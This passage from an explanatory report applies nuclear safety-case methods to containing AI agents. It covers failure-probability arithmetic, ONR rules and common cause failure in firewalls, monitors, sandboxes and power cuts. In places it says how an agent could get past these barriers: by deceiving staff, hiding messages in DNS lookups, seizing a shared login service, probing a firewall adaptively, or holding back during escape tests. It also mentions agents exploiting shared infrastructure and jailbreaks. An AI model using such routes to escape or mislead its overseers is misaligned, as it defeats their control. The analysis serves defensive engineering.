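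The secondary system used established British technology, according to a later written answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*. The nuclear inspectorate would not let the operator load fuel until inspectors had assessed the safety case. Current designs show the same preference. In its assessment of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) welcomed a hardwired protection system in safety class 1, the highest, alongside a main protection system in class 2.

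### Production excellence and independent confidence building

Sizewell B's operator still had to justify the software in the primary system. Engineers can use the records of thousands of similar relays to estimate how often a relay fails. Software, which does not wear out, fails because someone made a mistake in specifying or writing it, and it will fail in the same way whenever the triggering conditions recur. Component failure rates do not measure such mistakes. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) instead sets a two-part test.

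One part is production excellence, which concerns how the developers made the system. They should follow current standards for safety software, use a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check each phase of the work before installation. After installation, people who did not specify, design or manufacture the system should devise a demonstration that it works with the rest of the plant.

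The other part is independent confidence building. A team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, preferably using different methods from the developers, and also reviews the design process and the test programme. At Sizewell B this included static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes that analysis and cites the operator's work on showing that the program stored in the chips matched the source code. Without that check, analysts may approve a different program from the one that runs.

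Good results in one part do not make up for poor results in the other. If the independent team finds many faults, ONR regards this as evidence against the production process, even if the developers fix them all. The operator has to compensate for any weaknesses in production and justify the remedy. In a more recent design assessment, the reactor's designers identified significant shortfalls in the production excellence of FirmSys, a software platform they had proposed for class 1 safety functions. ONR accepted their programme of corrective work as suitable and considered that a hardware-based secondary system gave adequate diversity.

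ONR applies the test to some hardware too. Engineers can define a chip's logic in a hardware description language, which is code that specifies circuits. ONR tells inspectors to treat the result like software because it is similarly complex. The kind of kill switch that OpenAI's Richard Ho wants in AI hardware could fall into this group. If so, it would need the same scrutiny as software, and its designers could not simply argue that it is as dependable as a relay.

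### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, is the standard example of misplaced trust in software. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of these out of the new machine and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation of the accidents in 1993.

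The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger electron beam, which struck a metal target between the source and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The strong beam must never come on unless the target was in position.

At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The Therac-20's software contained the same fault, but that machine's hardware interlocks blew a fuse and prevented an overdose.

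The last overdose came from a different mistake. The software used a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero it skipped the check on the turntable's position. Repairing the Tyler fault would not have prevented this accident. A position switch wired directly to the beam supply could have prevented both, because its operation would not have depended on why the computer was wrong.

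A 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, although it had largely ignored software errors. The design did not support that figure. The same program controlled the beam and checked whether it was dangerous, so the machine had no separate safeguard to credit.

### A conventional barrier around an AI component

The same separation lets engineers use an AI component without proving it safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers three ways of combining AI with functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective control systems. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, use AI to help design one, or use a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls. The last option needs the least new theory. A supervisor keeps the equipment within fixed limits, and the safety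 argument is about the supervisor.

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) outlines a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. ONR and the nuclear site operator Sellafield Ltd gave input. The robot uses machine learning to interpret images for navigation. The paper analyses the hazard of a collision with the pond's structure or contents.

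In the simpler method, the robot has whiskers like a cat's. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. This barrier works no matter how badly the image classifier has performed, and engineers can analyse the whole chain from whisker to relay. The only claim the safety case needs about the robot's ordinary control is that it will not run into things so often that the switches wear out or frustrated operators disable them.

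The drawback is that a robot that only stops cannot steer around an obstacle, and a robot that cannot be recovered from the pond is a hazard on Anderson and Dennis's list. Their other method therefore lets the robot take evasive action. A collision sensor built with conventional technology works beside the image classifier, and a warning from either is enough to trigger avoidance. Explicit rules then determine the manoeuvre, and engineers verify those rules mathematically. A timer can trigger a complete stop if the robot does not react soon enough. The case still makes no claim for the machine learning. They believe the whiskers could be used now, while the tools for the more capable method are not yet mature enough.

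The example is favourable in several ways. The robot works in a confined pond, the assumed radiation dose from a collision is small, and several parts of the case are placeholders because no real robot exists. Most importantly, touch is a good direct measurement of an impending collision, and a conventional barrier can be simple only if the hazard has a simple physical sign.

### How far the argument carries to frontier models

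Sandia's principles have rough counterparts in an AI cluster, but a capable agent or the need to get useful work done weakens each of them.

| Principle | Possible counterpart in a cluster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No cable or radio link to the internet | Staff need to bring data in and take results out |
| Incompatibility | Staff keep the key for restoring network access on a device outside the cluster | An agent may deceive someone into using it |
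| Inoperability | A chip erases the key to stored, encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if someone opens the case | A running model's weights are already decrypted, and other copies survive |
| Independence | A power cut that uses neither the network nor its administrators' accounts | The power cut and the network cut may await a signal from the same monitor |

Most of the design argument still applies to a power cut. The laboratory can feed its servers through a contactor, a heavy switch that a small control current holds closed against a spring. If that current stops for any reason, the spring opens the switch and the processors lose power, so no program can keep running on them. Data centres have batteries and generators to prevent a loss of power, so the contactor has to sit between those supplies and the servers. Engineers also have to test for contacts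 that have welded shut, as they would in a reactor.

The argument covers the contactor but not necessarily the decision to open it. If the contactor opens only on a signal from a software monitor, the barrier claim has to include the monitor, as it does for Control Room.

The laboratory can avoid a complicated monitor by making the permitted behaviour simple. Suppose no traffic at all may leave the cluster on a particular cable. A small device can then open the contactor when it detects any outgoing signal, without judging what the signal means. Once staff permit DNS lookups or software updates, the device has to tell legitimate packets from disguised messages and loses most of its simplicity. For a hazard such as an agent quietly planting a flaw in research code, no equivalent of a whisker is known. The monitor then has to interpret behaviour, often with another AI model, and its design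 alone cannot justify much credit.

A one-way data link, or data diode, is another barrier that relies on physics. It has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other, so data cannot travel back along the fibre, whatever software runs on either side. Industrial sites often install these links to let measurements out while keeping attackers from getting in. To contain an agent, the laboratory needs the link installed the other way round, so that it carries data inwards only.

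A diode that only lets data into the cluster also blocks the logs that outside monitors need and the results that researchers want. If the laboratory adds an outward route for them, that route needs its own barrier claim. If staff carry results out on drives, the isolation depends partly on how well people inspect those drives. Either arrangement makes it harder to justify the claim that nothing harmful leaves the cluster, even though the diode itself remains easy to justify.

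Sandboxes and hypervisors are much less like the relief valve. A hypervisor is software that divides one computer into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. It shares processors, memory and often network equipment with the agent it contains, and in normal operation it has to handle a stream of requests from the agent's virtual machine. Engineers know many of the ways it can fail but have no complete list. In 2018, for example, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that had been in use for years. The flaws let programs read data that should have been out of reach. A hypervisor also has no natural safe state when it fails. Although a crash may stop the agent, a flaw may let it out while everything appears to work.

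A developer could still apply ONR's two-part test to a sandbox. The developer would need a written specification, evidence of careful production and an outside team to examine the exact version in use. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out, which provides some of the testing, but that testing isn't independent because OpenAI runs it. Under ONR's reasoning, a long list of successful breakouts would count against the sandbox even after engineers had fixed the fault behind each one, because it would suggest that the production process leaves such faults behind.

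The examination takes time, and cloud software changes constantly. Sizewell B's primary protection system runs on a platform from the 1980s, and NucNet reports that its maintenance contract could last another 45 years. A developer could get closer to those conditions by using a much smaller hypervisor, freezing its version and allowing only changes that reviewers have approved. But postponing an update can leave a known security hole open.

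The laboratory could instead treat its sandbox as Anderson and Dennis treat their image classifier, using it in daily operation but giving it no credit in the safety case. The sandbox would stop most attempts, and the case would rely on the inward-only link and the power cut. But this works only for agents that can do their job without the internet. If they need access, a software barrier has to filter the traffic, and the laboratory needs evidence of how often it filters it wrongly.

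## Estimating how often a barrier fails

A sound design gives the hypothetical laboratory reason to expect a barrier to work, but the laboratory also has to estimate whether it fails once in a hundred demands or once in ten thousand. Engineers calculate this figure for simple equipment from how often parts break and how long a broken part goes unnoticed, but they have to rely much more on testing for software.

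### Faults that stay hidden

If the contacts in the laboratory's power-cut contactor weld shut, nobody notices until someone tries to cut the power, because current normally flows through them. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and they look for such failures with periodic proof tests. Here, staff open the contactor on a fixed schedule and check that the servers lose power.

Let λ be the yearly rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests in years. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The barrier is therefore out of action for this fraction of the time:

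PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

A demand that arrives at a random moment has the same chance of meeting a dead barrier. If the contactor develops such a fault once in 50 years (λ = 0.02) and staff test it every year, the average PFD is:

0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01

Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.0008. The approximation works for a single channel (one set of equipment with no backup) as long as λ × T is well below 1.

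Testing a barrier more often can reduce the protection it gives. If each test takes the contactor out of service for eight hours while the agents keep working, monthly tests leave the cluster without it for 96 hours a year, or about 1.1% of the time, which more than cancels the gain from testing more often. The laboratory can avoid this by pausing the agents during each test.

The same arithmetic applies to mistakes in a firewall's settings. Suppose staff accidentally open a gap twice a year and a nightly scan finds it. The gaps alone then give a PFD of:

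2 × (1 ÷ 365) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0027

That is nearly three times the 0.001 that the laboratory claims for its network isolation, and it leaves out every other way isolation could fail. The scan would have to run about every nine hours to bring this part down to 0.001. Even then, the figure is right only if attempts arrive at random times, because an agent that tries the firewall every minute will find almost every gap.

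### What a proof test misses

ONR tells its inspectors to assume that a hidden fault exists until the next test that would reveal it. Some tests would miss the fault. For example, if staff press the contactor's button and check only that the control current has stopped, they will find a broken button but not welded contacts.

Suppose the test finds a fraction c of the dangerous faults, and the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul every L years. The average PFD is then:

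PFD ≈ (c × λ × T ÷ 2) + ((1 − c) × λ × L ÷ 2)

With a yearly test that finds 90% of faults and an overhaul every ten years, the contactor's PFD is 0.009 + 0.01 = 0.019. The 10% of faults that the test misses contribute more to the PFD than the 90% it finds. Monthly testing would reduce only the first term, so it could not bring the PFD below 0.01.

ONR therefore expects operators to show that proof tests are fully effective for every part that delivers the safety function. It also warns that operators may be too optimistic about automatic self-tests, and in its guide on computer-based systems it advises inspectors to reject any claim that self-tests catch 100% of faults.

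A proof test of OpenAI's Control Room could have the same weakness. If staff stopped a trial job every day, they would never discover an engine that someone had launched without the check. To find such engines, OpenAI would have to rely on its searches for them, which have their own miss rate.

### Integrity bands

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, groups PFDs into four safety integrity levels. These are the bands for a function that faces no more than one demand a year:

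| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Average number of demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For more frequent demands, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. This applies to the laboratory's network isolation because it faces ten attempts a year. A yearly proof test would add little protection, since an agent would probably encounter a fault before the testers did.

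A system needs more than a calculated PFD to qualify for a level. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and check the system, and these become stricter at each level.

### Counting demands without a failure

Because breakdown rates do not capture design faults in software, engineers can instead put the barrier through many trial demands. If its true PFD is p and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. They choose n so that a barrier with a PFD of p or worse would be unlikely to pass, which gives:

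n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − PFD)

| PFD to support | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A 95% confidence level means that a barrier with a PFD of 0.001 or worse would pass all 2,995 trials at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the PFD has a 95% chance of being below 0.001. That probability would also depend on what engineers had reason to believe before the trials. The formula applies only to a series of trials with no failures.

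ONR asks for high confidence, such as 99%, when an operator uses these tests to justify equipment. For a best estimate in a model of the whole plant's risk, it may accept 50% confidence, which requires about 7,000 failure-free tests for a PFD of 0.0001. The same test record supports a much lower PFD at 50% confidence than at 99%, so a PFD is hard to interpret without its confidence level.

The laboratory cannot wait for real demands, because at ten a year it would need 300 years to collect 2,995. Engineers can test some barriers much faster with artificial demands. Even if every trial of Control Room took the full 35 seconds and they ran the trials one after another, they could finish 46,050 in under three weeks. If there were no failures, the trials would support a PFD of 0.0001 only for obeying stop instructions, on the kinds of engine tested.

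ONR attaches several conditions to this kind of evidence. Testers should select trials at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand occurs in operation. No trial may affect another, so the system has to start each one in the same state. Its configuration should also match the one in use. Testers need a dependable way to judge whether each trial succeeded, which ONR says can be difficult. In a test of network isolation, for example, a script might record a message as blocked because no reply came back, even though a DNS lookup had already carried it out of the network.

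### The limits of testing

With enough time, it might seem, engineers could support any PFD they liked. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much time that would take. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

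t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. The most critical systems on airliners commonly have to meet a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A program would have to be observed running without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before there was even a 50:50 chance of it running a billion more.

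Observers who start with a favourable opinion need evidence for it too. A good record on earlier projects helps less than one might expect. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same reasoning gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success. Combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini found the improvement is not dramatic.

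Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time to failure less than fourfold. A repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers who need high confidence in the repaired program have to run it for a long time again, however well the previous version performed.

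Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in a 1993 paper on life-critical software. They also examined a possible way around it, which is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, then multiply the versions' failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and the experiments needed to show independence at such low probabilities would be just as impractical.

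These results concern extremely low failure rates, so a laboratory can still support a PFD of 0.001 with a few thousand well-chosen trials. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to measure it in one environment and predict it in another. This is a bigger problem for AI barriers, and it is another reason for a barrier claim to expire when a more capable agent arrives.

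### How much a regulator will accept

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers 0.0001 the lowest probability of failure on demand (PFD) that an operator can justify for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques, even with very strong evidence. Without a sufficiently robust justification, the operator can claim a PFD no lower than 0.3, or nearly one failure in every three demands. ONR chose 0.3 so that an operator who claims 0.1 clearly has to support the claim with evidence of production excellence and independent confidence building.

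Operators also cannot get around the ceiling by combining many small reliability claims. ONR is wary of safety cases that multiply modest PFDs from several computer systems whose main purpose is something else. A safety case should claim a combined PFD no better than about 0.1 for all such systems in one accident sequence.

ONR also limits the reliability that can be claimed for safety systems that use only one type of equipment, because a shared flaw can disable every identical unit at once. Its guide on safety systems normally sets the limit at one failure per 10,000 demands, and exceptionally at one per 100,000. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) also sets the limit for these common cause failures at one per 100,000 demands, which ONR judged to be the best that data and methods could support for a simple system. A complex or novel system might justify a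 claim of only one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, although an operator with exceptionally good data could argue for a better figure.

The hypothetical laboratory's firewall and monitor are both software. If it had no evidence beyond the fact that they seemed to work, and an inspector allowed a PFD of 0.3 for each, the expected harm would be:

10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 times a year

The laboratory's own figures gave a rate of once in 10,000 years. ONR's limits do not bind AI developers, and a real firewall may well do much better than 0.3, but the laboratory would have to produce evidence for nearly all of the difference.

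The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) drops the limit of one in 100,000 from the principle on common cause failure. Under the new wording, common cause failure, rather than the number of duplicate units, limits overall reliability. Claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as different designs and physical separation. The draft principles on claimed reliability, complexity and programmable systems contain no numerical limit either.

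Operators should not read this as permission to claim more. The draft is not final, and the 0.0001 ceiling for computer-based systems comes from a separate guide, which ONR is due to review in December 2026. ONR accepts test statistics only as support for its two-part test for software. A research report from ONR concluded that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately.

### Demands that look for the weak point

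The formula for failure-free demands includes one factor of 1 − p for each trial. This is valid only if every trial has the same chance, p, of defeating the barrier and later demands will have that chance too. Testers meet these conditions by selecting trials at random from real demands. An agent that chooses its next attempt based on the last one violates them.

Suppose a flaw in the laboratory's firewall lets through one in every 100,000 possible requests. The firewall has an excellent PFD of 0.00001 against random requests. There is about a 63% chance that 46,050 random trials would miss the flaw. If they missed it, the engineers could correctly report a PFD below 0.0001 for random requests. An agent that sent ten random requests a second would find the flaw in less than three hours on average. It could then repeat the request that got through, and the PFD for its later attempts would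 be close to 1.

The ten thousand failed connection attempts in the opening section have the same problem. They don't support any particular PFD, because they are only the attempts that some engineers happened to think of. A random sample of ten thousand real demands with the same result would support a PFD of about 0.0003 at 95% confidence.

Many developers test barriers with a red team, a group of people or models that deliberately attacks the system. Suppose a team gets through four times in 20,000 attempts. Its success rate of 0.0002 depends on which attacks it tried and how often, so it is not a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Most of the attempts may have been early guesses, and all four successes may have used a trick that the team discovered on the last afternoon. If the team had used that trick successfully another 1,000 times, its success rate would have risen to about 5%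 with no change to the barrier.

The estimate can be too high or too low. A skilled team may break in far more often than ordinary users would, and a team with two weeks may miss what an agent could find in two months. If the team never gets through, the developer learns that these attackers did not find a way in with the time and tools they had. That is useful evidence if the developer reports the time and tools with the result.

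A laboratory can recover a meaningful PFD by changing what it counts as a demand. For example, it could count one agent's whole eight-hour attempt to escape as a single demand. The agent may learn during the attempt, but the testers then reset everything and start again with a fresh copy. This is possible because software agents, unlike people, can begin each run with no memory of earlier ones. To support a PFD of 0.001 per run at 95% confidence, the laboratory would need 2,995 runs without an escape, which would take about ten days with 100 running at once.

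The result would apply only to that model, with that time limit and those tools. It would also depend on the test agents trying as hard to escape as a working agent might. If a model recognised the test and held back, thousands of runs without an escape would be little evidence that the barrier is reliable.

### Measuring the effort needed to get through

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does not use a PFD. Its hypothetical developer sells access to an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every question. The safeguards include training the assistant to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and account bans. Someone will eventually get past them, so the developer measures how long that takes and estimates how many attackers would give up first.

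Red-team members try to get the assistant to give useful answers to a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of one route to harm. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). The result for each member is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

Bans would keep interrupting this exercise, so the developer measures them separately. In the main evaluation, red team members keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past identity checks and open a new account, which determines the size of the penalty. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period tested.

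The curves go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. The annual risk in any scenario is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. Experts estimate these quantities, partly from tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant.

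In the model, safeguards delay the attacker. An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant needs r ÷ Q days to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r), the time the red team needed to evade them, before the same attacker reaches r requests and the same chance of success.

For example, suppose an attack takes 60 requests at two a day, and has a 10% chance of success once the attacker has all the answers and none before. That takes 30 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 60 days, it takes 90. Assume ten attempts a year, with half of the attackers willing to persist for 30 days but only one in 20 for 90 days:

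- without safeguards: 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successful attacks a year;
- with safeguards: 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 successful attacks a year.

If attackers with no assistant would succeed 0.01 times a year, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.04 successes a year. The developer multiplies that increase by the damage per successful attack and compares the result with the threshold it has set.

In this example, every attacker who persists for 90 days breaks the safeguards and gets the answers. The safeguards still prevent 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, because most attackers stop earlier. A red-team success rate would not have shown this benefit.

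### The assumptions behind the model

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. Attackers can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt. The number of attempts a year is fixed and spread evenly, and each attempt is independent of the others. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant. They also aim for a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

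They acknowledge that some of these are false but think that developers can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. Some will be difficult to make conservative. A capable assistant may attract people who would never have tried without one, so the number of attempts may rise. Attempts are not independent if one attacker publishes a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets the assistant to answer any question as if it had no safeguards.

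The red team also has to be at least as good as the attackers, on average, with equal resources and strong incentives. This requirement replaces random sampling in the argument, because the developer does not need a team that resembles the attackers if it can show that the team would break in sooner. The example case's evidence includes hiring people with a record of evading safeguards and paying them large sums when they succeed. For many other claims, including the estimates in the uplift model, the only evidence is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution if a safety case is sensitive to its details.

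### A warning signal during deployment

Once the assistant is on sale, far more people can look for weaknesses. The developer therefore keeps the red team working, possibly through a bug bounty programme (payments to outsiders who report flaws). The red team also searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would. The developer adds each new result to the uplift model.

This gives a warning before anyone causes harm. In the earlier example, suppose a new jailbreak cuts the evasion time from 60 days to 10, and 40% of attackers will persist for the resulting 40 days. The estimate rises from 0.05 successful attacks a year to 0.4 as soon as the red team records the change. The developer's policy is to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

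Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this and say the figure is arbitrary. To check it, they simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers needed time to carry out their plans. A month was therefore short enough. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts, which may be too optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news. If an attacker could cause large-scale harm within a few days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

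### Effort as a measure of containment

The example safety case covers people who misuse an assistant, and it assumes that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own. A laboratory that wants to contain an agent could still use its approach of measuring effort. For instance, the laboratory might claim that its network isolation withstood 10,000 hours of attack by agents at least as capable as those in the cluster.

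The laboratory decides how long an agent may run and how much computing power it gets, whereas a company selling an assistant can only guess at a human attacker's patience. If no job may run for more than 100 hours, the tested effort is 100 times what one agent can put in. Agents that work in parallel and share what they find reduce this margin, and 100 of them would eliminate it, so the laboratory has to add their hours together.

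A suitable red team is harder to find. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues can hire people who are better at evasion than a novice, but few people may be better at hacking than the strongest models. The laboratory would then have to use those models as the attackers, and they might deliberately underperform.

The laboratory also has much less than a month to respond, because an agent that finds a gap in the firewall may be able to use it within seconds. The red team's warning helps only if the red team finds the gap before a working agent does.

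## Arguing that barriers fail independently

The hypothetical laboratory's base calculation multiplies a PFD of 0.001 for network isolation by 0.01 for monitoring with shutdown. Even if both figures are correct, multiplying them is valid only if an agent that has got past isolation is no harder to catch than any other. The general rule is:

chance that both fail = PFD of isolation × PFD of monitoring given that isolation has failed

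The last term is a conditional probability. The two barriers are independent if it equals monitoring's ordinary PFD, so that news of a failure in isolation tells an engineer nothing about monitoring. Suppose instead that monitoring with shutdown fails 10% of the time when isolation has failed. The expected harm is then:

10 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year

That is once in 1,000 years, or ten times the base figure. Monitoring may still miss only 1% of the escapes that engineers stage to test it, because many of those are probably clumsy. An agent that gets past the firewall, however, is likely to be skilled, or to have stolen a password that also works on the monitor.

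Testing barriers separately therefore can't show that they are independent. The laboratory has to test monitoring on escapes that got past isolation, and monitoring would need to catch 299 of them without a miss to support a conditional PFD of 0.01 at 95% confidence. A red team is unlikely to find 299 different ways through a good firewall. If it repeats one trick 299 times, the laboratory learns only that monitoring catches that trick. So most of the case for independence has to come from examining what the barriers have in common.

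### Two channels and a shared cause

For duplicate equipment, engineers often use a simple correction called the beta-factor model. It divides each channel's failures into those that affect that channel alone and those that disable every channel at once. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that disable every channel.

Suppose the laboratory connects two identical contactors in series, so that either can cut the power. Each develops a dangerous hidden fault at a rate λ of 0.02 a year, and staff test both once a year (T = 1). One contactor alone has an average PFD of 0.01, so two independent ones might seem to have a PFD of 0.0001. The true figure is slightly higher because both contactors become less trustworthy as the year goes on. At time t after the test, the chance that both are faulty is about (λt)², and the average over the year is:

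(λ × T)² ÷ 3 = 0.02² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00013

If 10% of failures are shared, the pair behaves like a single contactor for those failures:

(β × λ × T ÷ 2) + ((1 − β) × λ × T)² ÷ 3 = 0.001 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

The second contactor is still worth having because it reduces the PFD from 0.01 to 0.0011. But a third identical contactor would affect only the smaller term and leave the PFD at about 0.001. The laboratory would gain more by reducing β to 1%, which gives a PFD of about 0.00023. It could also test the contactors alternately, six months apart. If staff check the second contactor whenever they find a fault in the first, a shared fault stays hidden for half as long on average, and the PFD falls to about 0.0006.

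β is hard to estimate. Engineers use records of similar equipment or score a design against a checklist. A laboratory with a new kind of barrier has few records to use, and the result is almost proportional to the β it chooses. British nuclear operators cannot rely on a favourable β alone, because ONR also limits the PFD they can claim for identical equipment. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) advises operators who need a lower figure to consider adding a different kind of system.

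### What barriers share

ONR distinguishes redundancy, diversity and segregation. Redundancy means having more equipment than the task requires, so that one part can fail without losing the function. The two contactors are redundant, which protects against random breakdowns but not against a flaw in their shared design. Diversity means doing the same job with equipment that differs in some relevant way, for example by replacing one contactor with a circuit breaker that works on a different principle. Segregation means separating equipment by distance or by a physical barrier, such as a fire-resistant wall, so that one fire cannot destroy both devices.

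A common cause failure requires a fault shared by several components and an event that triggers it in all of them before anyone can make repairs. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), a report on instrumentation and control, explains why software made such failures a greater concern. A software mistake can stay hidden in every channel until one unusual input makes them all fail at once, whereas engineers had assumed that common causes in older protection systems were slow processes such as corrosion.

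Two barriers in an AI cluster can share much more than code:

| What they share | How one cause could defeat both | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A dead supply stops the monitor and the device that acts on its signal | Separate supplies, or a design in which loss of power stops the agents |
| Network | An agent blocks the link that carries both alerts and stop instructions | A separate cable for stop instructions, with loss of contact treated as an instruction to stop |
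| Credentials | One stolen administrator account opens the firewall and silences the monitor | Separate accounts on separate login services |
| Supplier | Both products contain the same flawed software library | Different suppliers, checked down to the parts they buy in |
| Maintenance | A faulty update reaches both on the same night | Different maintenance teams and staggered updates |
| Design assumptions | Both designers assume that agents cannot hide messages in DNS lookups | Separate hazard analyses, with reviewers who question the common requirements |
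| Staff | An agent deceives the one engineer who approves exceptions for both | Different approvers, neither of whom can change both barriers |

Products from different suppliers can contain parts made by the same company. ONR wants operators to avoid a common sub-supplier where reasonably practicable, but acknowledges that linked global supply chains make this difficult. An AI developer could buy two monitors from different companies and find that both query the same language model.

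Maintenance is easy to overlook because it happens long after the design review. At one British power station, poor inspection and maintenance let corrosion spread through many safety systems. Some were so corroded that people disputed whether they would work if needed.

Points where separate systems meet need particular care. In a power station, these include control rooms and the places where many cables pass through a wall. In a cluster, they are more likely to be the login service, the job scheduler and the store of logs. Suppose the laboratory's firewall and monitor use the same login service, and each escape attempt has a one in 2,000 chance of giving the agent control of it. An agent that controlled the service could disable both barriers, so this route alone would cause:

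10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 harmful events a year

That is once in 200 years, and a better firewall would not change it. Designing the barriers to fail closed would not help either, because the service would appear to be working normally. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure in July, so a laboratory would need a good reason to assume that its own agents could not do the same. Under ONR's rule, such services should meet the same standard as the safety system that depends on them. The laboratory would therefore have to include the login service in both barrier claims, or give each barrier its own login service.

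### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped to make programs fail independently by having separate teams write them. In N-version programming, several teams work from the same specification without consulting one another, and the system takes a majority vote on their programs' results. A mistake by one team should then do no harm. The method was already in practical use by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310, for example, compared the outputs of two programs that controlled its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the outputs differed.

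The best-known test of the idea is reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs, each of which read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were strictly instructed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran the programs on a further million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

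The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The published counts also show how much a second program would have helped. Suppose a system uses two of the 27 programs, chosen at random, and fails only if both go wrong on the same input. An average pair would fail on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for an average single program. A second program would therefore reduce failures by a factor of more than 50, but the factor would have been nearly 2,000 if the programs had failed independently.

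About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from both universities shared faults with other programs, and so did the one by the most experienced real-time programmer.

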